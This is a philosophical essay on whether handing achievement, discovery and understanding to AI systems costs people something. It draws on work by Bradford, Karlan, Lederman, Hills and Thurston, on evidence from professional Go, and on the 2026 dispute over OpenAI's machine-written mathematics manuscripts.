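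If Clifton is right about people, the same should hold for machines. A reason to help existing people use their minds would not be a reason to fill a data centre with reasoning, and no amount of reasoning there would make up for a child who never learns to think. This fits the claim that exercising our abilities can't be delegated. But a perfectionist who accepts this view can no longer say that humanity ought to continue so that reasoning will continue, and must find another reason, perhaps in unfinished projects.

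### Bradford's account of achievement

Perfectionism as described so far values the exercise of human abilities whether or not it produces a result. People who praise the eradication of smallpox usually mean something more specific, that human beings *achieved* it. The most influential account of achievement is in Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015).

For Bradford, an achievement consists of a process that ends in a product, and neither is enough alone. The product of climbing Everest is standing on the summit, but someone who gets there by helicopter hasn't achieved the same thing. The process must also be difficult, so adding 3 and 5 is no achievement for an adult. Finally, the person must cause the product competently, which for Bradford means having enough justified true beliefs about what she is doing. A chemist who spills two liquids together and happens to produce a cure may have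 worked hard, but she hasn't competently caused the cure.

Bradford thinks that much of the value of an achievement comes from its difficulty. She compares two novels of equal quality, one by a writer who overcame great obstacles and the other by a writer who found it easy, and judges the first to be the more valuable achievement. On her perfectionist explanation, difficult work requires more from the will and from reason, and exercising these is good in itself. An achievement can have this value even if its product is otherwise worthless or the achiever is no better off for it.

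Several philosophers think Bradford's account gives difficulty too much weight. Sukaina Hirji imagines a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. The brother has every opportunity and writes superb poems, while the sister has to fit her writing around housework and writes worse ones. On Bradford's account, the sister's struggle could make up for the flaws in her poems, but Hirji thinks society wronged her by keeping her from achieving what her brother did. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a violinist who comes into existence with a virtuoso's abilities three seconds before a concert and plays Paganini flawlessly. His performance seems to be an achievement, although he has never struggled.

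Bradford could reasonably doubt our reaction to the violinist because he is so unusual, but Hirji's example is harder to dismiss. It suggests that capacities such as creativity matter as well as effort, and that making work harder can reduce what people achieve. Keeping work laborious is therefore a poor way to protect human achievement from machines.

### AlphaGo's win

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that this win had the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belonged to AlphaGo itself. Such systems often succeed through novel and insightful processes that their designers can't decipher. In *Coopting Artificial Achievement* (2023), Sharadin similarly calls very capable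 models high-achieving, and gives predicting protein structures and playing Go as examples.

If Kieval is right, Bradford faces a dilemma. She says that achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, but AlphaGo is not human. Either its win was an achievement without this value, so achievements are not always valuable, or the win did have this value, so the value is not distinctively human.

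Bradford could avoid the dilemma by denying that AlphaGo achieved anything, and Karlan gives two reasons to deny it. First, Go is not difficult for the program, which can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. Second, competent causation requires having beliefs and responding to reasons, and he thinks current systems lack most of what agency requires. He seems right about the first point on Bradford's theory, because difficulty in her sense is a matter of effort, and a computer running at full power isn't trying hard. But Karlan later uses the violinist to argue that an achievement need not be difficult. If so, it doesn't matter that Go is easy for AlphaGo, and his case rests entirely on the claim about agency, which may become weaker as systems change.

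The dilemma does less damage to the case for human achievement than it may appear to. If AlphaGo's win was an achievement with no value, then what matters is the exercise of human capacities, which people lose when they delegate. If the win was valuable, Lee's games were still valuable too. Karlan points out that perfectionists tell us to develop distinctively human capacities, which need not be unique to humans. If we discovered aliens who reason as well as we do, our reasoning would be no less worth perfecting.

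The second possibility, however, changes the result of the substitution test. If a machine's achievements can be as valuable as a person's, the world may contain as much achievement after delegation as before. Someone who objects to delegation would then have to say that achievement is good for the achiever, or that people have special reason to care about human achievement. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from Bradford's account, in which the value of an achievement doesn't depend on whether it benefits anyone.

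### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee retired in 2019, saying he had realised that he would not be at the top even if he became the best player, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He may have had other motives, including a dispute with the Korean Go establishment, but many people recognised the feeling. The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that the match hadn't felt like a victory for humanity in the way that conquering a disease or landing on the moon does.

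Karlan distinguishes several things that someone in Lee's position might regret. The most obvious is that no human will ever again be the best Go player. Karlan agrees that humans have lost this status but thinks it was worth little. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, being the best of them would hardly matter. When two great players meet and one always wins by a tiny margin, nearly all the value lies in the games they play. And Usain Bolt is no less impressive a sprinter because a fighter jet can outpace him.

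The comparison with the jet is fair about the value of sprinting, but it may miss part of what Lee lost. Sprinters never believed they were exploring the limits of speed, whereas top Go players could believe they were discovering how best to play Go and that nobody knew more about it than they did. After AlphaGo, they could no longer believe this. Lee's loss as a discoverer could be considerable even if his loss as a competitor is small.

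Another worry is that machines will make achievements too easy. If anyone can learn to play like a champion by memorising what a program recommends, doing so will no longer impress anybody. Karlan replies that human players are probably nowhere near the limit of their ability, so they will use the programs to reach a higher level, which will again be difficult. The recent history of chess is evidence for his view. Programs have been stronger than any human for more than twenty years, yet chess became more popular than ever, grandmasters still compete for large prizes, and players have adopted new openings from the programs.

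Karlan is more worried about *displacement*, in which people stop doing an activity altogether. Before the program AlphaFold, working out how a protein folds took great skill and ingenuity. People could still learn the skill for its own sake, but universities paid them because other biologists needed the answers, and AlphaFold provides those more cheaply. Go players are less likely to be displaced because they never delivered a useful product. Displacement is therefore most likely in useful work, which is also where human advancement takes place.

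He adds that the remaining opportunities may go mainly to the rich. Players and scientists who can afford the best programs will outperform equally talented people who can't, and in competitive fields those people will be shut out. Karlan wrote that he would be very surprised to see free programs with anything like AlphaGo's computing power in the near future. This was too pessimistic for Go, since free programs such as KataGo, running on an ordinary home computer with a good graphics card, play better than any human. The worry is stronger for scientific research, where the best systems are expensive and companies control access to them.

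### What happened to human Go

Go also provides evidence about whether people get better or worse when machines overtake them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each actual move and after the move the program would have made. A smaller difference indicated a better decision. The comparison required the program to evaluate about 58 billion positions that never occurred in the games.

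The quality of human moves improved significantly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo and similar programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also found that moves not seen in earlier games became more common and more closely associated with good play. They suggest that the programs encouraged professionals to break with tradition, and that this explains part of the improvement.

The study shows clearly that professional play changed after AlphaGo, but it is weaker evidence that players now think better. A program judged the moves, so a professional who memorised openings that programs rate highly would score higher without understanding them. Every professional also got access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

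Other work suggests that memorising explains only part of players' improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing a program's moves may not improve players' decisions much, but seeing its reasoning seems to. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), Choi and colleagues found that professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes after programs became available. The gains were largest early in the game, which could be because players memorised openings or because they had most to learn where positions are most uncertain. Younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI gained more, which gives some support to Karlan's worry about inequality, even though the programs are free.

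Programs may also become better teachers. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now explain their surprising moves in English. Earlier players had to work out the reasons from the moves and the program's estimates. If players improve by seeing the reasoning, these explanations could raise human play further.

Machines that surpass people do not have to make people less able. Go players improved after programs surpassed them, but they did so by continuing to play. Tournament rules require the human player to choose each move, and nobody saves money or lives by letting a program do it. Hospitals and drug companies have no such rule, and their staff may never get that kind of practice.

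### Achievement gaps at work

Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, examine workplaces, where that protection is missing. An *achievement gap* appears where people could once achieve something in their work and no longer can. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the output is, how far the worker's own contribution, rather than luck, produced it, how much effort or time the worker put in, and whether the worker acted voluntarily. Unlike Bradford, they don't require difficulty. An opera that came easily to Mozart is still a great achievement, and a professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does because she has already put in years of training.

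When a machine takes over an entire job, people can no longer achieve anything by doing it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in jobs that survive in altered form. People may maintain the machines, like the road crew who set up a musician's equipment. They may follow a machine's instructions, as warehouse workers do when software plans their routes. Or they may supervise, deciding what to make and leaving the machine to make it. Maintaining machines or following their instructions usually gives workers a smaller part in producing anything valuable. Supervisors keep a larger part, but only a few people can supervise, and even they may contribute less than it seems. AlphaGo's designers built the program and oversaw its use, but it found its own strategies, so Danaher and Nyholm deny that the designers were responsible in any meaningful sense for its winning moves.

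The road crew example is less worrying than they suggest. Most members of a road crew were never going to be musicians, and their work may be better than what they did before. To tell whether automation has created a gap for someone, we have to compare that person's new work with their old work, not with the best job at the same workplace.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, raises the same question about the whole economy. The weak version of the thesis is that automation creates some achievement gaps, and the strong version is that it leaves fewer opportunities for achievement overall. Scripter accepts the weak version but argues that nobody has established the strong one, because automation can also create opportunities for achievement.

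He calls the first *achievement spread*. When a machine takes over a subordinate task, less skilled people may be able to achieve more of what the task was for. Suppose ten specialists recognise 90 of every 100 cancers they see, a thousand ordinary doctors recognise 60, and software brings everyone up to 95. If each doctor sees 100 cancers a year, the total recognised rises from 60,900 to 95,950. The specialists have lost their special skill, but many more doctors can now save patients whose cancers they would have missed.

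The other is an *achievement swap*, in which a machine frees people for different tasks that are also worth achieving. An economist told Scripter that statisticians once spent much of their time on hard, tedious calculations. Software now does these, and economists work on designing their models, which is just as difficult and more enjoyable. When cash machines arrived, bank tellers made a similar but smaller swap, from counting out notes to advising customers.

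Scripter himself raises the best objection to spread. A company might invent a device that lets anyone cure any disease by touch. Its users would save many patients, but nobody would call the cures achievements. He answers that doctors still have difficult work after software takes over diagnosis, such as surgery and explaining treatments to patients. That is true for now, but his answer weakens with each task that machines take over. The extra 35,050 diagnoses greatly benefit patients either way. Whether they are also achievements for the doctors depends on how much skill the rest of the treatment requires.

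Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and collecting parcels at speed for a whole shift is still hard. In his view, workers lose control over their own movements and freedom from constant surveillance, which he calls an *autonomy gap*. The distinction matters because a manager who thinks the problem is a lack of achievement might offer prizes to the fastest workers, who would still have to follow the scanner's instructions at every step.

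### Sharing in what others achieve

A worker with a small part in an advance may still share in the achievement, as Knutzen's relay runners share in the victory. Daniela Vacek wrote about *collective* and *vicarious* achievement in work published in 2025. In ordinary terms, an achievement is collective if several people bring it about together, as the vaccinators who eradicated smallpox did. It is vicarious if someone gets credit through a connection with whoever brought it about. A football supporter who says "we won" is claiming this kind of credit.

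People built the machines and trained them on human writing, so whatever the machines discover may partly be a collective achievement of humanity. But building a machine that makes a discovery is a different achievement from making the discovery. Parents who raise a novelist may have done something admirable and difficult, but they haven't written the novels. Similarly, AlphaGo's victory was a triumph for the people at DeepMind, who had solved a problem that defeated computer scientists for decades, but their achievement was building a program that could win.

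A vicarious share is even less use to a perfectionist, because being connected to someone who exercises a capacity is not the same as exercising it oneself. Such a share may still matter to people. Many who had nothing to do with the moon landing were proud of it, and a society whose machines made every discovery might be proud of its machines. Véliz's reaction to AlphaGo suggests that people feel this pride less readily when a machine beats a human.

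### A drug and the team that found it

Suppose ten researchers want a drug against a parasite. How much of the achievement is theirs depends on how much of the work they delegate to machines.

If the team uses an AI system as a tool, they pick an enzyme that the parasite needs, the system predicts the enzyme's shape, and they design and test a molecule to block it. Predicting the shape would once have been an achievement in its own right, so the system's part leaves a small gap in what the team achieved. But finding the drug is plainly their achievement, because they did something difficult and knew what they were doing.

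When the system works as an assistant, it proposes 200 molecules. The researchers reject most of them as likely to be toxic, alter three using what they know about the parasite, and find that one of the three works. They share the credit, at least with the people who built the system, but finding the drug is still the researchers' achievement because it depended on their judgement. With worse judgement, they would probably have rejected the right molecule. If they merely test the molecules in the order the system lists them and the first one works, finding the drug is no longer their achievement, even though the system is still officially an assistant.

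When the system is an agent under human direction, the researchers give it the name of the parasite, a budget and some safety limits. Six months later it reports a drug that works. At this grade, finding the drug stops being the team's achievement. Almost any sensible instructions would have led to the same molecule, so the researchers' competence doesn't explain the discovery. Their role is similar to that of Pope Julius II, who commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling that Michelangelo painted. The researchers may have achieved other things, such as choosing a disease that everyone else neglected, noticing a dangerous flaw in the system's plan, or running a difficult clinical trial. If they had to stop and redirect the system several times because they understood the parasite better than it did, their role would again resemble the one they had when the system was their assistant.

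Hard work alone doesn't make the discovery the researchers' achievement. Suppose the system has no robots, and the researchers carry out its experiments by hand without knowing their purpose. The work is exhausting, and they may do it superbly. But their achievement is the laboratory work, because they competently caused the measurements and not the discovery. On Marx's view, they may still have something worth having, because they are meeting the needs of people with the disease.

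With full replacement, the system also chooses which parasite to attack, and the researchers may not learn of the drug until it is on sale. They have achieved nothing, individually or as a team. They can still try to find out why the drug works, which may be difficult enough to be an achievement even if the system already has the answer.

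## Discovery and understanding

If a machine finds a drug, people can still find out why it works. Whether that makes up for not having found it themselves depends on what makes discovery worthwhile, and people who praise discovery usually value several things about it. Fermat's Last Theorem helps separate them. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof in about 1637, but nobody published one until Andrew Wiles did in 1995.

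Wiles spent about seven years *seeking* a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which other mathematicians had sought without success for three and a half centuries. He also had the distinction of *being first*, which nobody else can now have. Almost anyone can *know that* the theorem is true, because a reliable source is enough. Anyone may read the proof, but few people *understand why* the theorem is true, because that takes years of training.

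If a machine proved the next such theorem, it would be the first to do so, and everyone could then know that the theorem is true. The effect on seeking and understanding is less obvious.

### Lessing's choice

The German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing valued seeking the truth more than having it. In *Eine Duplik* (1778), written during a theological quarrel, he imagined God offering him a choice. God held all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the ever-active drive to seek it, on condition that Lessing would always be in error. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left, since pure truth was for God alone.

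Real inquirers hope to find what they are looking for, so it is hard to tell how much they value the search itself. In Lessing's thought experiment, God's left hand holds a search for truth with no prospect of success. Anyone who chooses it must think that seeking is worth something even if it never leads to the truth.

However, Lessing chose as he did because he thought that searching enlarges a person's powers, whereas possession makes people calm, lazy and proud. This is a perfectionist reason, and it suggests that he valued the search partly for what it did to the searcher. To isolate the value of seeking itself, we have to suppose that the right hand also holds every ability that a lifetime of searching would develop. Someone who still chose the left hand would value seeking for its own sake.

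Fewer people would probably choose to seek the truth if they knew they would always be wrong. A physicist who knew in advance that all her theories would be false might find it hard to care about them. It is also odd to seek the truth and refuse it when someone offers it. Lessing could answer that a climber who wants to reach the summit still turns down a helicopter ride. That answer is good when nobody needs anything from the summit, but not when lives depend on getting there. Lessing's choice therefore supports, at most, the claim that seeking has some final value.

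A mathematician can ignore a machine's answer and go on seeking, so machines don't force Lessing's choice on anyone. But she can't be looking for something that nobody has found, and how much she loses depends on how much it matters to be first.

### Lederman's argument about discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman presents, and then rejects, an argument that it would be an enormous loss if machines took over discovery. He begins with the race to the South Pole, which Roald Amundsen reached in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag, and was devastated to have come so far "without the reward of priority". Lederman thinks worthwhile discoveries in science and mathematics are scarce in the same way, because each can be made for the first time only once. If machines make all the remaining ones, people will no longer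 be able to devote their lives to discovery. So if discovery is valuable in its own right, automating it could be an irreparable loss for humankind.

Lederman admits that part of him would like this argument to work, but he denies that discovery is valuable in its own right. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had been any worse. Unlike the alien, Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter because of what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself and solutions to practical problems.

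His verdict on Fleming seems right, and a similar case really happened. In 1897 a French army doctor, Ernest Duchesne, described in a thesis how a mould could destroy bacteria, but hardly anybody read it. People who hear about Duchesne may feel sorry for him, but they don't usually think less of Fleming.

But the alien changes very little about Fleming's life. He still notices in 1928 that mould has killed the bacteria on one of his plates, and works out what has happened. Human beings still learn about penicillin from him. The example shows that being the first in the universe to discover something matters little, but it leaves open whether it would matter if Fleming had discovered nothing.

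To test that, suppose the alien's notes on penicillin arrive on Fleming's desk in 1927, and he follows the instructions. The same patients recover, and Fleming may enjoy reading the notes and understand them perfectly. He has everything on Lederman's list, but he has not discovered anything, and human beings owe their knowledge of penicillin to the alien. If this life seems to lack something that the real Fleming's life had, discovery has some value beyond priority and beyond its effects. A scientist who delegates a problem to a machine is in the same position as the Fleming who received the notes.

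The difference between discovering something and learning it from others is hard to see with penicillin, because the lives it saved matter so much more than Fleming's achievement. Those lives also depended on Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford, who turned his observation into a usable medicine more than a decade later. The difference is clearer with a theorem that has no practical use. A mathematician who proves it herself seems to have something she would lack if she had looked it up, even if she enjoyed and understood it equally well either way. On Bradford's account of achievement, only proving it would be an achievement of hers.

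Anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject Lederman's conclusion, but also to doubt the argument he was attacking. If what matters is finding things out for oneself, discoveries are not scarce. A ten-year-old who works out why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has made a discovery, even though people have known the answer for more than two thousand years. Machines can't use up discoveries of this kind, so losing them need not be irreparable. But people would have to avoid being told the answers, which would become harder as answers became easier to get.

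Machines would permanently take away the chance to add to what humanity knows. Fleming had that chance even though the alien made the discovery first, because the alien never told anyone. Lederman says that he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it", and that he would find little comfort in learning what machines had already discovered. He attributes this to his upbringing and expects later generations to have better values. But the wish to contribute something that other people lack isn't obviously a mistake. Marx thought a worker loses something close to this kind of contribution when nobody needs the product.

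### Why being told is not enough

Lederman accepts that some understanding is good in itself, even if "someone or something has gotten there first". If he is right, people could still have much of what makes inquiry valuable when machines make the discoveries, provided people can get the understanding from the machines.

The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that nobody can get understanding simply by being told. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she treats it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, find the right reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Testimony can pass on knowledge that something is true, and even knowledge of the reason, but it doesn't by itself pass on these abilities, just as a description of cycling doesn't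 enable someone to ride. Hills is best known for applying this to moral questions, but mathematics provides simpler examples.

The square root of 2 is *irrational*, which means that no fraction equals it. To prove this, suppose √2 = a/b, a fraction in its lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and a is even too. Let a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is also even. But a fraction with an even top and an even bottom isn't in its lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

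A pupil could memorise the proof that √2 is irrational, accepting each line because her teacher assured her it was correct. She would then know that √2 is irrational, and she could state the reason. If she understood the proof, she could also prove that √3 is irrational, by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3". She could also see why the proof doesn't work for √4, which is 2, because a number whose square is divisible by 4 must be even but need not be divisible by 4. Her teacher could tell her about √3 and √4 as well, but she would be stuck again at √5 unless she learned to adapt the proof herself.

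Kenneth Boyd objects in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that testimony is sometimes enough for understanding. If a neighbour says that the kitchen burned because somebody left a pan on the stove, we understand at once why it burned. Hills can reply that we already knew how stoves start fires and needed only one more fact. Both can therefore agree that how much a person learns from an explanation depends on the abilities she already has. A number theorist might understand a machine's proof from a two-page summary that would mean nothing to most people. If students stop training because machines prove the theorems, fewer people will understand even the best explanations.

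By the substitution test, a machine can establish for a mathematician that a theorem is true, just as someone else can fetch her water from the well, but understanding why it is true is like being fit, which no one else can do for her. What she gains from a machine's proof therefore depends on what she does with it.

| What she does | Does she know that the theorem is true? | Does she understand why? | Has she found it out herself? |
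|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a reliable report of the result | Yes | No | No |
| Checks the proof with a computer | Yes, on better evidence | No | No |
| Studies the proof until she can adapt it to new cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves it unread and finds her own proof | Yes | Usually | Yes, but not first |

### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston, who won mathematics' most famous prize, the Fields Medal, in 1982, thought the purpose of the subject was understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he said we should ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because asking how they prove theorems already assumes too much about what they are trying to do.

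One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases. The proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. He compared them to people with a new computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't really want a list.

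By this standard, machines have sometimes taken over work without much loss to mathematics. Lederman describes William Shanks, a nineteenth-century Englishman who calculated π to 707 decimal places by hand but made a mistake at the 527th. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of primes, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Almost nobody would have understood numbers better for having the table, whether a person or a machine made it.

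Thurston also described how a human being can drive others out of a field, as people now fear machines will. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years most other people had left the field. Mathematicians were advising students not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought interesting questions remained, but that he had given people theorems without giving them his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think as he did and left many of the results for them to prove, and that field grew.

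Thurston was describing his own career, and there may have been other reasons why one field shrank and the other grew. But his account suggests that how mathematicians share a result, and whether they leave anything for others to do, matters more than how fast the prover works, and that it may not matter whether the prover is human.

Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, asked what would happen to mathematicians' values if machines became very good at proving theorems. He imagined a program that works through the graduate textbooks on its own, after which mathematicians everywhere run copies of it. Mathematicians now admire results largely because they were hard to prove, which would make less sense if a program could prove them overnight. Venkatesh wrote that mechanisation "will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Lederman quotes this line and takes him to suggest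 that mathematicians might come to care less about getting answers and more about human understanding.

Thurston's essay defended understanding decades before machines could compete with him. This is evidence against the cynical view that mathematicians would be adopting understanding as an easier goal after losing to machines at discovery. Still, Lederman is right that he and his colleagues grew up in a culture that gave its prizes to whoever made a discovery first.

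If understanding is the aim, it remains unclear who has to have it. Most accounts of scientific progress assume that it consists of improvements in what scientists themselves believe, know or understand. In *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?* (2023), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that it should instead depend on the people *for whom* scientists make progress, including other scientists, doctors, engineers, teachers, policymakers and the general public. On his view, a result contributes to progress if it puts these people in a position to know or understand more.

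On Dellsén's account, science is much easier to delegate. If scientific progress is an improvement for the people who receive results, a machine can produce it. The results have to be available in a form people can use, so a proof locked in a company's files would not count. But a machine's discovery could be scientific progress for human beings without being human advancement. So people who think we lose something even when a machine explains its discoveries perfectly are concerned about something other than scientific progress as Dellsén defines it.

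### The 722 manuscripts

In autumn 2026 mathematicians faced a situation much like the one Venkatesh had imagined. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The model took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

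Three days later 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration, and one of them posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding and insight. They think that people reach that goal slowly and by talking to one another, and that AI companies racing to solve famous problems are pursuing a different aim.

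On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of one model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by a model the company already sold to the public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. It also reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them, and it hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve.

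The Riemann hypothesis would explain a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

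It is less certain how much of this anyone *knows* to be true. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but reports differ on how many. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 problems, while Leech and colleagues say 42% had a complete Lean proof. By either figure, most of the problems did not have one. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs like these are normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors,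 possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Even a complete Lean proof proves only its formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when 2 and 3 are treated as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may change meaning. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

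The Navier–Stokes proof had a related problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result could be correct, but mathematicians who read the paper to understand the proof would be studying an argument that the computer never checked.

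Understanding the results has been harder still. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was kinder about the texts he had looked at and said they cited other people's work better. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, promises better exposition in future and says it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

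Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and then proofs by computer. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. He says it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what a machine produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

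The comparison with finite groups is helpful but incomplete. No single person had that whole proof in mind, but a human being wrote each part and could answer questions about it. When a machine writes all the parts, mathematicians have to start from nothing. Nguyen could fairly reply that they have hardly had time to start. Nobody can tell from the first two months how well they will understand these proofs in ten years.

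The release affected seeking and being first much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's suggestion that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Buckmaster also accuses OpenAI of copying his approach to Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies, but the problem for these mathematicians doesn't depend on who is right. A doctoral student needs a new result to graduate, and if a machine publishes hers first, it is no longer new, however clearly the machine explains the proof.

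The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release had advanced the subject at all. It asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to science that "centres human understanding", according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. On Dellsén's account, the denial is too strong, because a correct, published proof of a useful theorem is progress for an engineer who relies on it, even if no mathematician has yet understood it. The association's position is more defensible if it means only that mathematicians themselves have gained much less than the number of theorems suggests.

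### Who chooses the questions

In mathematics, it isn't clear how much OpenAI delegated to its model. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people handed over both the choice of question and the search for the answer, which comes close to full replacement.

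The companies describe their own AI research as less automated than that. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities". More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. By the standards used here, the intern is an agent under human direction.

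Anthropic estimated in the same month that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. The increase is probably real, since a rating method that inflated the August figure would presumably have inflated the February one too. The 26% figure itself is harder to trust, because it depends on what the rating models classified as leading.

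Outside researchers have found that doing research work is easier to automate than judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went much the same way.

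Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense. Once someone has stated a conjecture, a computer can often check whether a proof of it works. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide whether an experiment bears on the question and whether the answer is worth having. If this pattern lasts, people will keep doing that part of discovery longest. However, the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested were older than the one used for the 722 manuscripts, so the pattern may already be changing.

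### A correct proof that nobody can follow

On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, including a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe elementary particles, is mathematically sound. The proof ran to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI let a committee of five physicists decide when to publish it. They released the Lean code first and the pages later. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI presented the result as part of a Millennium Prize Problem, although the official description of that problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. According to Woit's later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee mostly checked that the code matched the claims written in words. Even people who trust the code can therefore disagree about what it proves.

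To set those disputes aside, suppose a machine proves a famous conjecture in ten million lines of code, and no one doubts the proof. The computer accepts every line, and several independent teams confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture exactly. A person can check any one line in about 30 seconds, so checking them all would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. Forty-two mathematicians could finish in a year, and each could truthfully report that her share was correct, but none of them would have any idea why the conjecture was true.

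They would know *that* it was true, and so would everyone who trusted them. That could be very valuable. If the theorem guaranteed that a code was unbreakable, banks could use the code. But suppose a mathematician wanted to know whether the theorem still held when she weakened one of its conditions. She would be stuck, like the pupil at √5, and would have to ask the machine again.

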